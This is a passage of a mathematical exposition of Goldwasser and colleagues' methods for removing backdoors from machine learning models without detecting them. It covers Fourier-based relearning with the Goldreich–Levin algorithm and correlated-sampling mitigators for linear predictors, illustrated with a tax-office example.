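The definition applies only if the suspect model is accurate enough and the population distribution belongs to the right family. Goldwasser and colleagues treat only the second condition as a security assumption.

A mitigator can do little with an inaccurate model. The defender does not need to trust Eve to provide an accurate one, because the defender can measure accuracy using on the order of 1/ε₀² clean samples. Suppose the labels are yes or no and the mitigator needs a loss of at most 2%. About 26,500 samples are enough to estimate the loss to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, so the defender can reject any model whose measured loss is above 1%.

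This check can fail for reasons unrelated to Eve. The loss counts errors against the true labels, including errors caused by noise, so if even the best possible model is wrong on 5% of filings, no seller can supply a model that passes. Eve's model in the original example, with its loss of 10%, would also fail. In both cases the defender learns that the check failed before relying on the result.

The condition on the population D is harder to verify. The paper's theorems require D to have uniformly distributed inputs and structured labels, and the defender usually has to rely on prior knowledge for both. If D lacks either property, the guarantee no longer applies.

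A defender can sometimes test the structure too. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Kong and Valiant that, under certain assumptions, tests whether labels are close to a linear function. They also suggest that for some global mitigators, one might prove that an accurate output implies a suitable D. Without such a proof, good accuracy after mitigation is weak evidence of safety, because Eve's original model was also accurate.

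### Whether the definition removes the threat

The mitigated answer can be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues accept this and do not aim to recover the true label of each input. If 1% of filings are genuine exceptions to an otherwise linear rule, a mitigator with h as its canonical model gives roughly the linear answer on all of them. An honest seller's model may have learned some of these exceptions, and mitigation then replaces right answers with wrong ones, so the comparison with washing one's hands is a little generous. The procedure keeps the average loss below ε₁, but ε₁ can be larger than ε₀, and individual filers may be worse off than if the office had used an honest model without mitigation.

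Eve may also profit from mistakes that she did not cause. She can work out what the canonical model looks like, find filings on which it errs, and sell that knowledge. The definition does not prevent this, but anyone with the same information and computing power could do it too, and an honestly trained model could be exploited in the same way. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) sets a different standard, under which a defence must either answer most of an attacker's chosen inputs correctly or flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

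A more technical gap concerns the word "canonical". The formal definition requires that a suitable G_ideal exist and not depend on f, but it does not require G_ideal to be harmless. A mitigator that removed all of Eve's influence but always approved filings from its own author would still meet the definition of security. Its canonical models would have the same flaw, so its output would match them, and one person's filings would barely affect the average loss.

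Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a user who would be happy to take predictions from the canonical distribution should also trust the mitigator's output, provided that the dissimilarity measure captures everything the user cares about in the predictions. Their defence of the definition covers this case, but the user has to judge whether both conditions hold for each mitigator separately. A linear function that fits the population is easy to accept as benign. Whether a band of δ₁ captures what the user cares about depends on the use, and it may not for an office that audits at a sharp threshold.

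"Removing Backdoors from Machine Learning Models without Detecting Them" compares its argument with the usual case for *differential privacy*, a standard for computing statistics from personal data. Its proponents tell people not to worry about contributing their records, because the published result will be essentially the same with or without them. An insurer might raise a smoker's premium after reading a study of smokers, but it would almost certainly have done so without that person's record. Similarly, a taxpayer may suffer from an error in the canonical model, but would have suffered from it even without Eve. The mitigator's task is more demanding in one respect, because its output must stay the same when the whole suspect model changes to any other accurate one, whereas differential privacy compares results that differ by one person's data.

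Differential privacy measures dissimilarity by the largest value of ln(P(A)/Q(A)) over all events A, where P and Q are the two distributions of results. Goldwasser and colleagues rank the security this gives below that of their total variation result and above cutoff-loss security. This ranking makes sense for the values people use in practice. If the privacy measure can be as large as 1, the probability of an event can rise from 10% to 27%, whereas a negligible total variation distance leaves it at almost exactly 10%. Mathematically, though, neither measure is always stricter. A negligible total variation distance allows an impossible event to become possible with negligible probability, which makes the privacy measure infinite.

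## Relearning a clean model from its large Fourier coefficients

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a global mitigator that builds a new model from clean samples and uses Eve's model only to decide what to measure. It achieves total variation security, but it requires the inputs to be uniformly random n-bit strings and the true labels to be close to a function that Fourier analysis can describe with a limited number of *parities*.

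### Parities and Fourier coefficients

The formulas are simplest if every bit is +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, and every yes-or-no label too. The *parity* of a subset S of the n positions is then the product of the bits in S,

χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, over all i in S.

It is −1 if an odd number of those bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. The *Fourier coefficient* of a function f at S is its correlation with that parity,

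f̂(S) = E[f(x) · χ_S(x)],

where E denotes the average over all inputs. If f takes only the values +1 and −1, the coefficient equals the share of inputs on which f agrees with the parity minus the share on which it disagrees.

Every function of n bits is a sum of parities weighted by its coefficients, f(x) = Σ f̂(S)χ_S(x), where S runs over all 2ⁿ subsets. The majority of three bits, for instance, is

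Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

It has four coefficients of ±½, and all the others are zero.

*Parseval's identity* is E[f(x)²] = Σ f̂(S)². If f takes values ±1, its squared coefficients add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² of them can have absolute value at least τ. For the difference between two functions, the identity becomes E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = Σ (f̂(S) − ĝ(S))², so if two functions are close on average, all their coefficients are close. Eve can therefore make her model as wrong as she likes on a few chosen inputs while hardly changing any of its coefficients.

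The *degree* of a function is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero coefficient. The majority of three bits, for example, has degree 3. A *junta* on d bits depends on only d of the n bits, so its degree is at most d. A decision tree that tests at most d bits on any input also has degree at most d, even if it tests different bits on different inputs.

A function is *τ-heavy* if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. The majority of three bits is ½-heavy. Any function f with values ±1 and degree d ≥ 1 is 2^(1−d)-heavy. To see this, let g be 1 where f is −1, and 0 elsewhere. As a polynomial in bits that are 0 or 1, g has whole-number coefficients and degree at most d. Replacing each bit by (1 − x)/2, where x is ±1, turns the coefficients into multiples of 2^(−d). Since f = 1 − 2g, the coefficients of f are multiples of 2^(1−d).

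### Searching among 2ⁿ subsets

A defender who can query f can estimate any one coefficient by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over random inputs. But 100 bits have about 10³⁰ subsets, far too many to try in turn. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin solved this problem in 1989 for cryptography, and Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour later applied their solution to learning. The algorithm finds all coefficients of size θ or more as follows.

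1. Put all subsets into one bucket.
2. Split each bucket in two, according to whether the next position belongs to the subset. After k rounds, the subsets in a bucket agree on which of the first k positions they include.
3. Estimate the *weight* of each bucket, which is the sum of the squares of its coefficients.
4. Discard every bucket with an estimated weight below θ²/2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all n positions have had their turn. Each remaining bucket then contains a single subset.

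A bucket that contains a coefficient of size θ has weight at least θ², so it survives every round as long as the estimates are accurate to within θ²/4. Every surviving bucket then has a true weight of at least θ²/4. The weights sum to at most 1, so at most 4/θ² buckets survive each round, and the whole search takes at most 8n/θ² estimates. *Quantum boolean functions* (2008) uses the same argument for a quantum version that splits each bucket in four, and gives a bound of 16n/θ².

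The remaining difficulty is to estimate the weight of a bucket that may contain an astronomical number of subsets. Write each input as a beginning y of k bits and an ending z of n − k bits, and let U be the positions that the bucket's subsets include among the first k. For a fixed ending z, average f(y, z)χ_U(y) over all beginnings y. The result is a function of z, and its Fourier coefficients are the coefficients in the bucket. By Parseval's identity, the weight is therefore

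W = E_z[(E_y[f(y, z) · χ_U(y)])²].

To estimate W, the algorithm draws one ending z and two independent beginnings y and y′, multiplies f(y, z)χ_U(y) by f(y′, z)χ_U(y′), and averages the product over many draws. The Kushilevitz–Mansour version in *Affine OneMax* (2021) draws more beginnings for each ending, averages over them, and squares the result.

This step requires queries because the two inputs must have the same ending. In the first round on 100-bit inputs, they must share their last 99 bits, which two random samples almost never do. Each input on its own is uniformly random, as in self-correction, so Eve cannot concentrate her errors on the inputs the algorithm will query.

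When the function is the majority of the first three of 100 input bits, the first split gives two buckets of weight ½, and the second gives four of weight ¼. The third gives eight buckets, four of them with weight zero. From then on, the algorithm examines eight buckets in each round and keeps four, for a total of 790 estimates.

According to *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016), a straightforward implementation takes on the order of (n/θ⁶) · log(n/(δθ)) queries, where δ is the probability of failure. For fixed θ and δ, the running time in *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) grows only like n log n. The method also works when the inputs are strings of digits modulo a prime p instead of bits, as in *Cubic Goldreich-Levin* (2022), where each bucket splits into p smaller ones.

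### The list from Eve, the numbers from nature

The mitigator has three steps.

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model f. Except with negligible probability, the resulting list contains every subset S for which |f̂(S)| is at least 2τ/3, and none for which it is below τ/2.
2. Draw m clean samples (x, y). For each S on the list, let ḡ(S) be the average of y · χ_S(x) over these samples.
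3. Output the model g(x) = Σ ḡ(S)χ_S(x), where S runs over the list.

The algorithm uses Eve's model to choose which subsets appear in g and the clean samples to set their coefficients. It discards the sizes of Eve's own coefficients.

The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers labels between −1 and 1 and measures loss by the average squared error. It assumes that Eve's model has a loss of at most ε₀, that some τ-heavy function h also has a loss of at most ε₀, and that ε₀ is no larger than (τ/6)². The mitigator is then total variation secure, and its output has a loss of at most ε₁ except with negligible probability. The defender can choose any ε₁ above ε₀. The number of clean samples is on the order of

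(s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)),

and the number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/τ and s. The sample count does not depend on n.

Eve's model f is within a root-mean-square distance of √ε₀ of the labels, as is h, so f and h are within 2√ε₀ of each other. By Parseval's identity, each coefficient of f is within 2√ε₀ of the matching coefficient of h, and 2√ε₀ is at most τ/3. If ĥ(S) is nonzero, its size is at least τ, so |f̂(S)| is at least 2τ/3 and S is on the list. If ĥ(S) is zero, |f̂(S)| is at most τ/3 and S is not on the list. The list therefore consists of the subsets where h has a nonzero coefficient, whichever accurate model Eve supplied.

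More than one τ-heavy function may be this close to the labels. But the same argument applies to any two of them, so they have nonzero Fourier coefficients on the same subsets, and the list of these subsets depends only on the population distribution.

The method is secure because g depends only on the list and the clean samples. Eve's choice of model can affect g only if the search fails, which happens with negligible probability.

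The list has at most 4/τ² entries, since each has a coefficient of at least τ/2 in f. With the stated number of samples, each ḡ(S) is within ½τ√(ε₁ − ε₀) of the labels' true correlation with χ_S. Summed over the list, the squares of these errors add at most ε₁ − ε₀ to the loss. Off the list, the coefficients of g and h are all zero. The loss of g is therefore at most that of h plus ε₁ − ε₀, and so at most ε₁.

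For yes-or-no labels, the mitigator outputs the sign of g(x). A wrong answer has a squared error of 4, so the squared loss is four times the error rate, and the limit on Eve's error rate becomes (τ/12)². The guarantee is also weaker, because it only keeps the error rate after mitigation below some ε₁, which must exceed 4ε₀. A model that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs might be wrong on slightly more than 0.4% after mitigation.

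### A backdoor in a majority vote

Suppose a tax filing consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, all equally likely, and its true status is the majority answer among the first three. Eve's model reports this status correctly unless ten of the other answers match a secret pattern, in which case it reports the opposite. She sells the pattern to her clients.

One filing in 1,024 (0.098%) matches the pattern, which is below the limit of (τ/12)², or 1/576 (0.17%) for τ = ½. Changing a model's answers on a fraction p of inputs moves each coefficient by at most 2p, or about 0.002 here. The actual change is half as large. The four coefficients of ±0.5 shrink to ±0.499, and 4,092 other subsets gain coefficients of about ±0.001. Each of these subsets combines one of the original four with some of the ten positions in Eve's pattern.

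The search lists subsets with coefficients above 1/3 and leaves out those below 1/4, so it returns the original four subsets. The tax office then needs about 800 clean samples to estimate all four coefficients to within 0.2, with a one in a million chance of failure. The errors in g(x) add up to at most 0.8, too little to change its sign on any input. The new model therefore agrees with the majority function on every possible filing, including those of Eve's clients, although nobody has learned the pattern or whether there was one.

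### How much error the method tolerates

The limit of (τ/12)² falls quickly as the degree rises, but it is stricter than necessary for yes-or-no labels. Goldwasser and colleagues derive it from their theorem on squared error, which also covers small changes spread over all inputs. Two functions with values ±1 either agree on an input or differ by 2. If Eve's model and h are each wrong on at most a fraction ε₀ of the population, they disagree on at most 2ε₀ of it, and each coefficient differs by at most 4ε₀. An error rate of up to τ/12 therefore keeps every difference within τ/3, and the rest of the proof still holds.

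| Degree d | τ = 2^(1−d) | Limit in the corollary, (τ/12)² | Limit by direct counting, τ/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.17% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.043% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0.0027% | 0.52% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.0000026% | 0.016% |

Under the corollary, a model for a truth of degree 10 may make at most one error in 38 million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a defender would need about 110 million clean samples without an error. Direct counting raises the limit to one error in about 6,100, which is still demanding. Both limits apply to the true labels as well as to Eve's model.

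The table assumes that the defender knows only the degree. The majority of three bits has degree 3 but is ½-heavy, so its limit under the corollary is 0.17% rather than 0.043%. If the tax office had not known that the majority is ½-heavy, it could not have used the corollary to rule out Eve's backdoor, but the algorithm would still have removed it.

For squared error, the method cannot tolerate a much larger ε₀. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a true function with two coefficients equal to τ, at subsets S₁ and S₂. Eve could supply a model that lacks the S₁ term or one that lacks the S₂ term, and each has a squared loss of τ². If the limit on ε₀ were τ², the mitigator would have to produce nearly the same output from both. But the search can't find a coefficient that the model doesn't have, so each list lacks a different subset. They conclude that going beyond τ² would take new ideas. The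 limit could still rise a little above (τ/6)², because the proof only needs 2√ε₀ to stay below τ/2, so a more precise search would work for any ε₀ below τ²/16.

This counterexample does not apply to yes-or-no models, because removing a term generally leaves values other than ±1. Yes-or-no models have their own limit at τ/2. Suppose a filing is fraudulent exactly when d particular answers are all yes. The coefficients are then multiples of τ = 2^(1−d), and a model that calls every filing honest is wrong on only a τ/2 fraction of filings. Querying that model cannot reveal which d answers matter.

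Eve does more damage by hiding a subset than by adding a false one. If a false subset got onto the list, the coefficient estimated from the clean samples would be close to its true value, usually near zero. But the clean samples can't restore a subset that is missing from the list.

### Is it cheaper than retraining?

The defender could do without Eve's model by using the *low-degree algorithm* of Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan, which estimates the coefficient of every subset of up to d positions from random samples, without queries. This is practical for small d. In the example with 100 answers, there are 166,751 subsets of up to three positions, and about 850 clean samples are enough to tell the coefficients of ±½ from zero. The mitigator needs nearly as many clean samples, and its search also takes roughly 87 million queries to Eve's model if each of the 790 estimates has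 to be accurate to within 1/36. A tax office that knew the degree was at most 3 should therefore retrain from scratch.

At degree log₂ n, the low-degree algorithm has on the order of n^(log n) subsets to examine, which grows faster than any polynomial, but the mitigator runs in polynomial time because a ±1-valued function of this degree is 2/n-heavy. Goldwasser and colleagues give this as their example of mitigation that takes less computation than learning.

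The advantage is in growth rates, and the method is still impractical at ordinary sizes. For 1,024 bits and degree 10, the low-degree algorithm must examine about 3 × 10²³ subsets. The standard query count for the Goldreich–Levin search includes a factor of 1/θ⁶ and exceeds 10²⁰, even without constants and logarithms.

Mitigation mainly saves time, and saves few if any samples. The original analysis of the low-degree algorithm required about n^d log n samples, but Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021) showed in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* that for a fixed degree the number only has to grow like log n. Their method estimates all the coefficients from the same samples and sets the small estimates to zero, which keeps many tiny errors from adding up. It still has to go through all roughly n^d subsets.

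At degree log n, their bound is no longer polynomial in n. *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) gives a more general bound, proportional to the number of relevant subsets, here those with nonzero coefficients, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidates. A function of degree d with values ±1 has at most 4^(d−1) nonzero coefficients, because each has a square of at least 4^(1−d) and the squares add up to 1. At degree log₂ n this is n²/4, so a polynomial number of samples contains enough information to learn the function from scratch. For 1,024 bits, degree 10, a squared error of 0.01 and a one in a million chance of failure, this bound is about 32 billion samples, compared with about 6 billion for the mitigator. Both are upper limits, and the true requirements may be much lower.

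The hard part of learning from scratch is therefore finding the right subsets in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, so Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a 1993 conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas on log n bits from random samples. If someone found such an algorithm, this particular case for mitigation would be much weaker.

Parities are a second case, based on a different conjecture. A single parity has only one nonzero coefficient, of size 1, so it is 1-heavy even if it involves hundreds of bits. If the labels contain no noise, it is easy to learn from samples alone, since each sample gives one linear equation modulo 2 and slightly more than n samples usually determine the parity. With noise, some of the equations are false, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve them. This problem is called *learning parity with noise*, and cryptographers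 are confident enough that it is hard to base encryption on it. Given queries to an accurate model, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the parity quickly.

The mitigator tolerates only limited noise, which weakens the example at moderate sizes. At the corollary's limit of 0.69%, about one in 1,000 sets of 1,000 samples is free of noise. A defender with 1,000-bit inputs could therefore keep drawing samples and solving the equations as if they were all true, and would soon succeed without Eve's model. At the 8.3% noise that direct counting allows, the chance of a noise-free set is about 1 in 10³⁸, so this approach is hopeless. It also fails at the lower noise rate when inputs are longer.

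### An earlier protocol with an untrusted helper

The two-step method of listing the large coefficients and then estimating each one is much older than the work on backdoors. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes it and cites Kushilevitz and Mansour. In that version, both steps use the same trusted function.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) had already divided the two steps between an untrusted source and a trusted one. Its *verifier* has random samples of the true labels but cannot choose the inputs. Its *prover* can look up the label of any input but may lie. The verifier runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm and passes each query to the prover. To catch a dishonest prover, it arranges the queries so that it already knows the answers to a random part of them from its own samples. It then uses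 its samples to estimate the coefficients on the resulting list. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) later reduced the number of samples needed to one that depends on the number of large coefficients but not on n.

The 2020 protocol already divided the work the way the mitigator does. Shafi Goldwasser and Jonathan Shafer worked on both papers, although the later one does not cite the earlier. The protocol can also handle a prover who adapts each lie to the previous queries, and it does not require the true labels to be close to a function with few nonzero coefficients. But the verifier has to check the answers, and may reject the prover and be left without a model. The mitigator checks only the average accuracy of Eve's model and always produces an output.

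The guarantees differ too. The 2020 definition requires any model the verifier accepts to be nearly as accurate as the best one in the class. A dishonest prover could still steer the verifier towards one accurate model over another, and a backdoor under the 2024 definition is nothing more than that. The later proof rules this out by showing that every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list.

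## Correcting a single prediction when the truth is linear

Many models predict a number from other numbers, such as a tax bill from the amounts entered on a filing. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues give two local mitigators, which correct the prediction for one input at a time. Both assume that the true labels lie close to a linear function h, which may include a constant term. Each input is a list of n real numbers, drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region X. (A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, as a ball or a box does.) The defender wants h(x\*) at an input x\* that Eve may have chosen, and can query a model f that Eve may have corrupted on a small part of X.

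### Why the finite-group method fails

Over a finite group, the self-corrector combines the program's answers at two points, each uniformly random. The natural counterpart for real numbers is to draw u uniformly from X and compute f(u) + f(x\* − u). This equals h(x\*) if both answers are right and h has no constant term.

The first query is safe because u is uniform. The second query is uniform over a mirror image of X shifted by x\*. Eve may have chosen x\*, and much of this region may lie outside X, where the defender knows nothing about the model's accuracy.

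In high dimensions, nearly all of the shifted domain can lie outside the original one. Let X be the ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and x\* a point on its surface. The shifted ball overlaps X in a lens that fits inside a ball of radius √3/2, or about 0.866. Volume grows like the 100th power of the radius, so the lens contains less than a millionth of X's volume, and the second query almost always falls outside X. Eve can also corrupt the whole lens with no noticeable loss of accuracy, which makes the few queries that land inside it useless too.

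### Two uniform points on one line

The *correlated sampling lemma* of Goldwasser and colleagues solves this problem. It produces two points that lie on a line with x\* and are each uniformly distributed over X, wherever x\* is.

1. Draw x uniformly from X.
2. Follow the ray from x\* through x until it leaves X, and let t be the length of this segment.
3. Draw a new distance r′ between 0 and t with density n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ, and let x′ be the point on the ray at that distance from x\*.

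The third step is easy because t·U^(1/n) has the required density when U is uniform between 0 and 1. The defender must also draw uniform points from X and find where a ray leaves it, which is simple for a ball or a box.

To see why x′ is uniform, describe each point of X by its direction from x\* and its distance r. A narrow beam of directions from x\* widens with distance, and in n dimensions its cross-section at distance r is proportional to r^(n−1). Given its direction, a uniformly random point of X therefore has a distance with density proportional to r^(n−1). Because X is convex, its points in that direction form a segment from distance 0 to some distance t, and the density must integrate to 1 over this segment, so it is n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ. The distance of x has this density. The procedure keeps the direction of x and draws a new distance from the same density, so x′ has the same distribution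 as x.

If x′ were drawn uniformly from the segment instead, Eve could spoil many of the second queries by corrupting a small part of X. Suppose X is the unit ball in 10 dimensions and x\* is its centre. A uniform draw from the segment lands within 0.63 of the centre 63% of the time, but a ball of radius 0.63 contains less than 1% of the volume of X, because 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.0098. Eve could corrupt this inner ball, keep her model right on 99% of the population, and spoil 63% of the second queries. With the correct density, she would spoil fewer than 1% of them.

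The mistake is an instance of the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*. A random point has probability zero of lying exactly on a given line, and conditioning on an event of probability zero gives different results depending on the limit used to define it. If the line is the limit of ever thinner tubes of constant width, points on it are uniform. If it is the limit of ever narrower cones with their tips at x\*, the density is proportional to r^(n−1). The mitigator fixes a direction from x\*, so the cone limit is the correct one. Vafa and colleagues point out that the same problem makes the finite-field method for polynomials fail over the real numbers, where its successive points on a line are no longer uniform.

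### Extrapolating back to x\*

Along the ray, h is a straight line in the distance from x\*. It has the form αr + β, where β is the wanted value h(x\*). Its values at two distances r and r′ determine the line, and extending it back to distance zero gives the estimate

g = (1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x′), where λ = r/(r − r′).

Take n = 10, let x\* be the centre of the unit ball, and suppose h is 2 + 3r along the ray. If r is 0.972 and r′ is 0.871, the correct answers at the two points are 4.916 and 4.613. The value of λ is about 9.6, so the estimate is −8.6 × 4.916 + 9.6 × 4.613, which equals 2 when the weights are not rounded.

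The large weights are a problem if Eve's answers are slightly off. Errors of 0.01 in opposite directions at the two points shift the estimate by (8.62 + 9.62) × 0.01, or 0.18, so errors can grow up to about 18-fold. The two distances in the example are typical, since in 10 dimensions a quarter of all points are closer to x\* than 0.871 and a quarter are farther than 0.972. Nearly all the volume is far from x\*, so the mitigator has to extrapolate a long way from two points that are close together in distance from x\*.

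If the two points are very close together, λ is very large and the estimate is useless. The basic mitigator therefore discards every pair with |λ| greater than 4n. It draws 320s pairs, where s is the security parameter, and outputs the median estimate from the pairs it keeps.

The theorem assumes that Eve's model and h each miss the true label by more than δ/20n on at most 1% of the population. For *every* input x\*, the mitigator's answer is then within δ of h(x\*) with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−s). This is cutoff-loss security with h as the canonical function. Setting s = 16 brings the failure probability below one in a million and requires 5,120 pairs and at most 10,240 queries, regardless of the number of input coordinates.

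Eve's model and h are within δ/10n of each other on at least 98% of the population. In each pair that the mitigator keeps, the absolute values of the two weights add up to at most 8n + 1 ≤ 9n. If both points are among the 98%, the estimate is therefore off by at most 9n × δ/10n = 0.9δ. A pair is bad if it contains a point outside the 98%, which happens with probability at most 4%. A pair passes the |λ| test with probability at least 1/8, so even if bad pairs pass more often than good ones, at most 4% ÷ 1/8 = 32% of the kept estimates are bad on average. The median is off by at most 0.9δ whenever more than half the estimates are, which is almost always the case with this many pairs.

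The constants are conservative: a direct calculation shows that about 78% of pairs pass the test in any dimension, rather than one in eight, so at most about 5% of the kept estimates are bad. Under the theorem's own assumptions, a defender who drew pairs until 15 had passed would fail with probability less than one in a million, and would need only about 20 pairs on average.

The pseudocode queries the model at both x and x′, whereas the printed proof uses a true label at x and queries the model only at x′. If the algorithm worked as the proof describes, every pair would need a clean sample, but the theorem claims that the mitigator needs none. The bound of 0.9δ also holds for the pseudocode, because it allows an error of δ/10n at each point and the model stays within that error at x just as it does at x′. The 4% already includes the chance that the model exceeds that error at either point.

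### What Eve can do inside the band

The mitigator needs few queries but a very accurate model. To keep every predicted tax bill within $200 of the canonical one, Eve's model has to be within $1 of the true bill on 99% of filings if there are 10 input coordinates, and within 10 cents if there are 100. The linear function h must meet the same requirement. Tax bills that depend on brackets and exemptions are unlikely to be that close to linear.

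Some of this growth in error comes from the proof's loose constants, but much of it is real, and Eve can exploit it. Take the 10-dimensional ball with x\* at its centre again, where 99% of inputs lie farther than 0.631 from x\*. Suppose Eve adds an error of 5.42 × (0.815 − r) dollars to a perfect model, where r is the distance from x\*. The error falls from +$1 at distance 0.631 to −$1 at the surface, so the model is off by at most $1 on 99% of inputs. Because the added error is linear in r, extrapolating from any pair of points reproduces it exactly at the centre. Each estimate is therefore $4.42 too high, and so is their median, however many pairs the defender draws. In 1,000 dimensions, the same method moves the answer by $434. Eve can use a gentler slope to move the answer by any smaller amount, or the opposite slope to lower it.

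At the centre of a ball, the defender could avoid this particular attack by averaging the answers at x and at the opposite point −x, which is also uniform. The average would be off by at most $1 on nearly all draws. But no such trick works for every region and every x\*. Suppose X is a cone with its tip at x\*, and let r be the distance from the tip along the axis, as a fraction of the cone's height. This r has the same density n·r^(n−1) as before, so the numbers in the attack stay the same. However, Eve's added error is now a linear function of the input, so her whole model is exactly linear. The truth could be that same linear function, so the defender cannot detect the error with any number of queries and needs clean samples.

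### Measuring the bias with clean samples

The improved mitigator uses clean samples to estimate this bias and subtract it. It assumes that the labels have *benign noise*, meaning that each label is y = h(x) + η, where the noise η does not depend on x, is symmetric about zero, and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The scale of the noise must also be at most about 0.3δ/n if Eve's model is allowed to miss the label by more than δ/n on up to 1% of the population. The model can be arbitrary on that 1%, and the theorem allows this fraction to be as large as 10%.

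These assumptions are stronger in one respect than those of the basic mitigator. The improved version requires every label to follow the linear rule apart from the noise, whereas the basic mitigator allows 1% of the true labels to be far from h.

For each clean sample (x, y), the mitigator finds a second point x′ by correlated sampling. It keeps the pair if neither weight exceeds 4n in absolute value, and then computes two numbers:

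- g = (1 − λ)·y + λ·f(x′), an estimate of h(x\*) that uses the true label at x and Eve's model at x′;
- b = (1 − λ)·(f(x) − y), the error of Eve's model at x, multiplied by the weight of x.

The error of Eve's model at x′, multiplied by λ, distorts g. The defender has no label for x′, so it can't measure this error. But x and x′ are interchangeable, since each is a random point at a random distance along the same ray. Apart from noise, the weighted error at x′ therefore has the same distribution as the weighted error at x, which the defender can measure using the label for x.

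In the attack on the 10-dimensional ball, g is too high by $2.21 on average. This is half the earlier figure, because only one of the two values now comes from Eve. The average of b is also $2.21, so subtracting b from g removes the bias.

The mitigator always takes b from a different pair than g. Eve's contribution to g and the correction are therefore independent draws from the same distribution, so their difference is distributed symmetrically around zero. If both came from one pair, they might depend on each other and the symmetry could fail. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example of two quantities that are equally likely to be (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). Each quantity alone is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, but the first minus the second is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise.

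The proof concludes from this symmetry that the corrected estimates are spread symmetrically around h(x\*), so the mitigator is exactly unbiased. This is true if the labels have no noise. With noise, the proof of exact unbiasedness has a small gap, because it adds two symmetric quantities that are not independent, and such a sum need not be symmetric. Writing out the terms shows that each corrected estimate equals an exactly symmetric quantity plus the noise η of a single label. A median can't move by more than the largest change in any of its inputs, so any remaining bias is at most a small multiple of δ/n, which would help Eve very little.

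### Averaging medians

The corrected estimates are centred on the right value but widely scattered. Some may be wildly wrong, because Eve's model can give any answer on a small part of the population. These outliers could badly distort a plain average.

The usual remedy is the *median-of-means*, which splits the numbers into batches, averages each batch, and takes the median of the averages. According to *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013), algorithms for streaming data use it heavily. The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) shows that for any distribution with finite variance, the method controls error about as well as if the data were normally distributed. It can handle a few extreme values because they spoil only a few batches, but Eve's outliers can be common enough to reach most of the batches.

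Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of the numbers are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the remaining third all equal some huge value c. The defender wants the centre of the first group, which is zero. With batches of two, five ninths contain at least one outlier, so most batch averages are corrupted. With large batches and c = 1,000, nearly every batch average is close to 333, and so is their median. Batches of one don't help, because the median of the raw numbers is +1 and doesn't approach zero as the sample grows.

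The improved mitigator, *mean-of-medians*, reverses the order by taking the median of each batch first and then averaging the medians. Outliers now matter only if they make up about half of a batch, which practically never happens when they are a third of the population and a batch contains 1,000 numbers. In the example, almost every batch has a median of +1, so the final estimate is about 1 instead of 333.

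The estimate still isn't zero because the outliers all lie on one side. The mean-of-medians resists large outliers in this example, but the theorem about it doesn't apply because it requires the whole mixture to be symmetric. The condition holds if half the outliers equal −c and the other half equal +c. Each batch median is then about equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the average of 1,000 medians, each from a batch of 1,000 numbers, is typically within about 0.03 of zero, however large c is. On the same data, the median-of-means typically has an error of about 0.7 if c is 1,000 and about 700 if c is a million.

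Symmetry is essential because the median is an unbiased estimate of the mean for symmetric distributions but generally a biased one otherwise, as *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) notes. The mitigator therefore has to subtract the bias before taking medians. A single median of all the estimates would also be unbiased, but it might never converge. If half the values were −1 and half +1, it would keep coming out as one or the other however many estimates were used, whereas the average of many medians approaches zero.

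Zhong, Huang and colleagues used the mean-of-medians in *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) for symmetric noise with tails so heavy that its mean may not exist. Goldwasser and colleagues later showed that the method also withstands arbitrary noise chosen by an adversary. They use √m batches of √m numbers and assume that at least two thirds of the numbers fall within a distance B of the centre. The error then shrinks roughly like B/m^(1/4), which is slower than the 1/√m of an ordinary average. They mention a 2023 algorithm by Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel that converges faster, but prefer the simpler method for a security mechanism.

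### How large is the gain?

With s clean samples and 2s queries, the improved mitigator turns a model error of δ/n into an error of at most

(1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4))·δ,

except with a probability that is negligible in s. If s is √n·ln(n), the theorem simplifies this to δ/n^(1/10) for large enough n. The error then grows by a factor of n^(9/10) instead of one proportional to n.

With this choice of s, the factor ln(s)/s^(1/4) falls below n^(−1/10) only when n reaches about 3 × 10⁵¹, apart from a few trivially small values of n. For n = 1,000,000, s is about 13,800 samples and the factor is 0.88, while the simplified rate n^(−1/10) would give 0.25.

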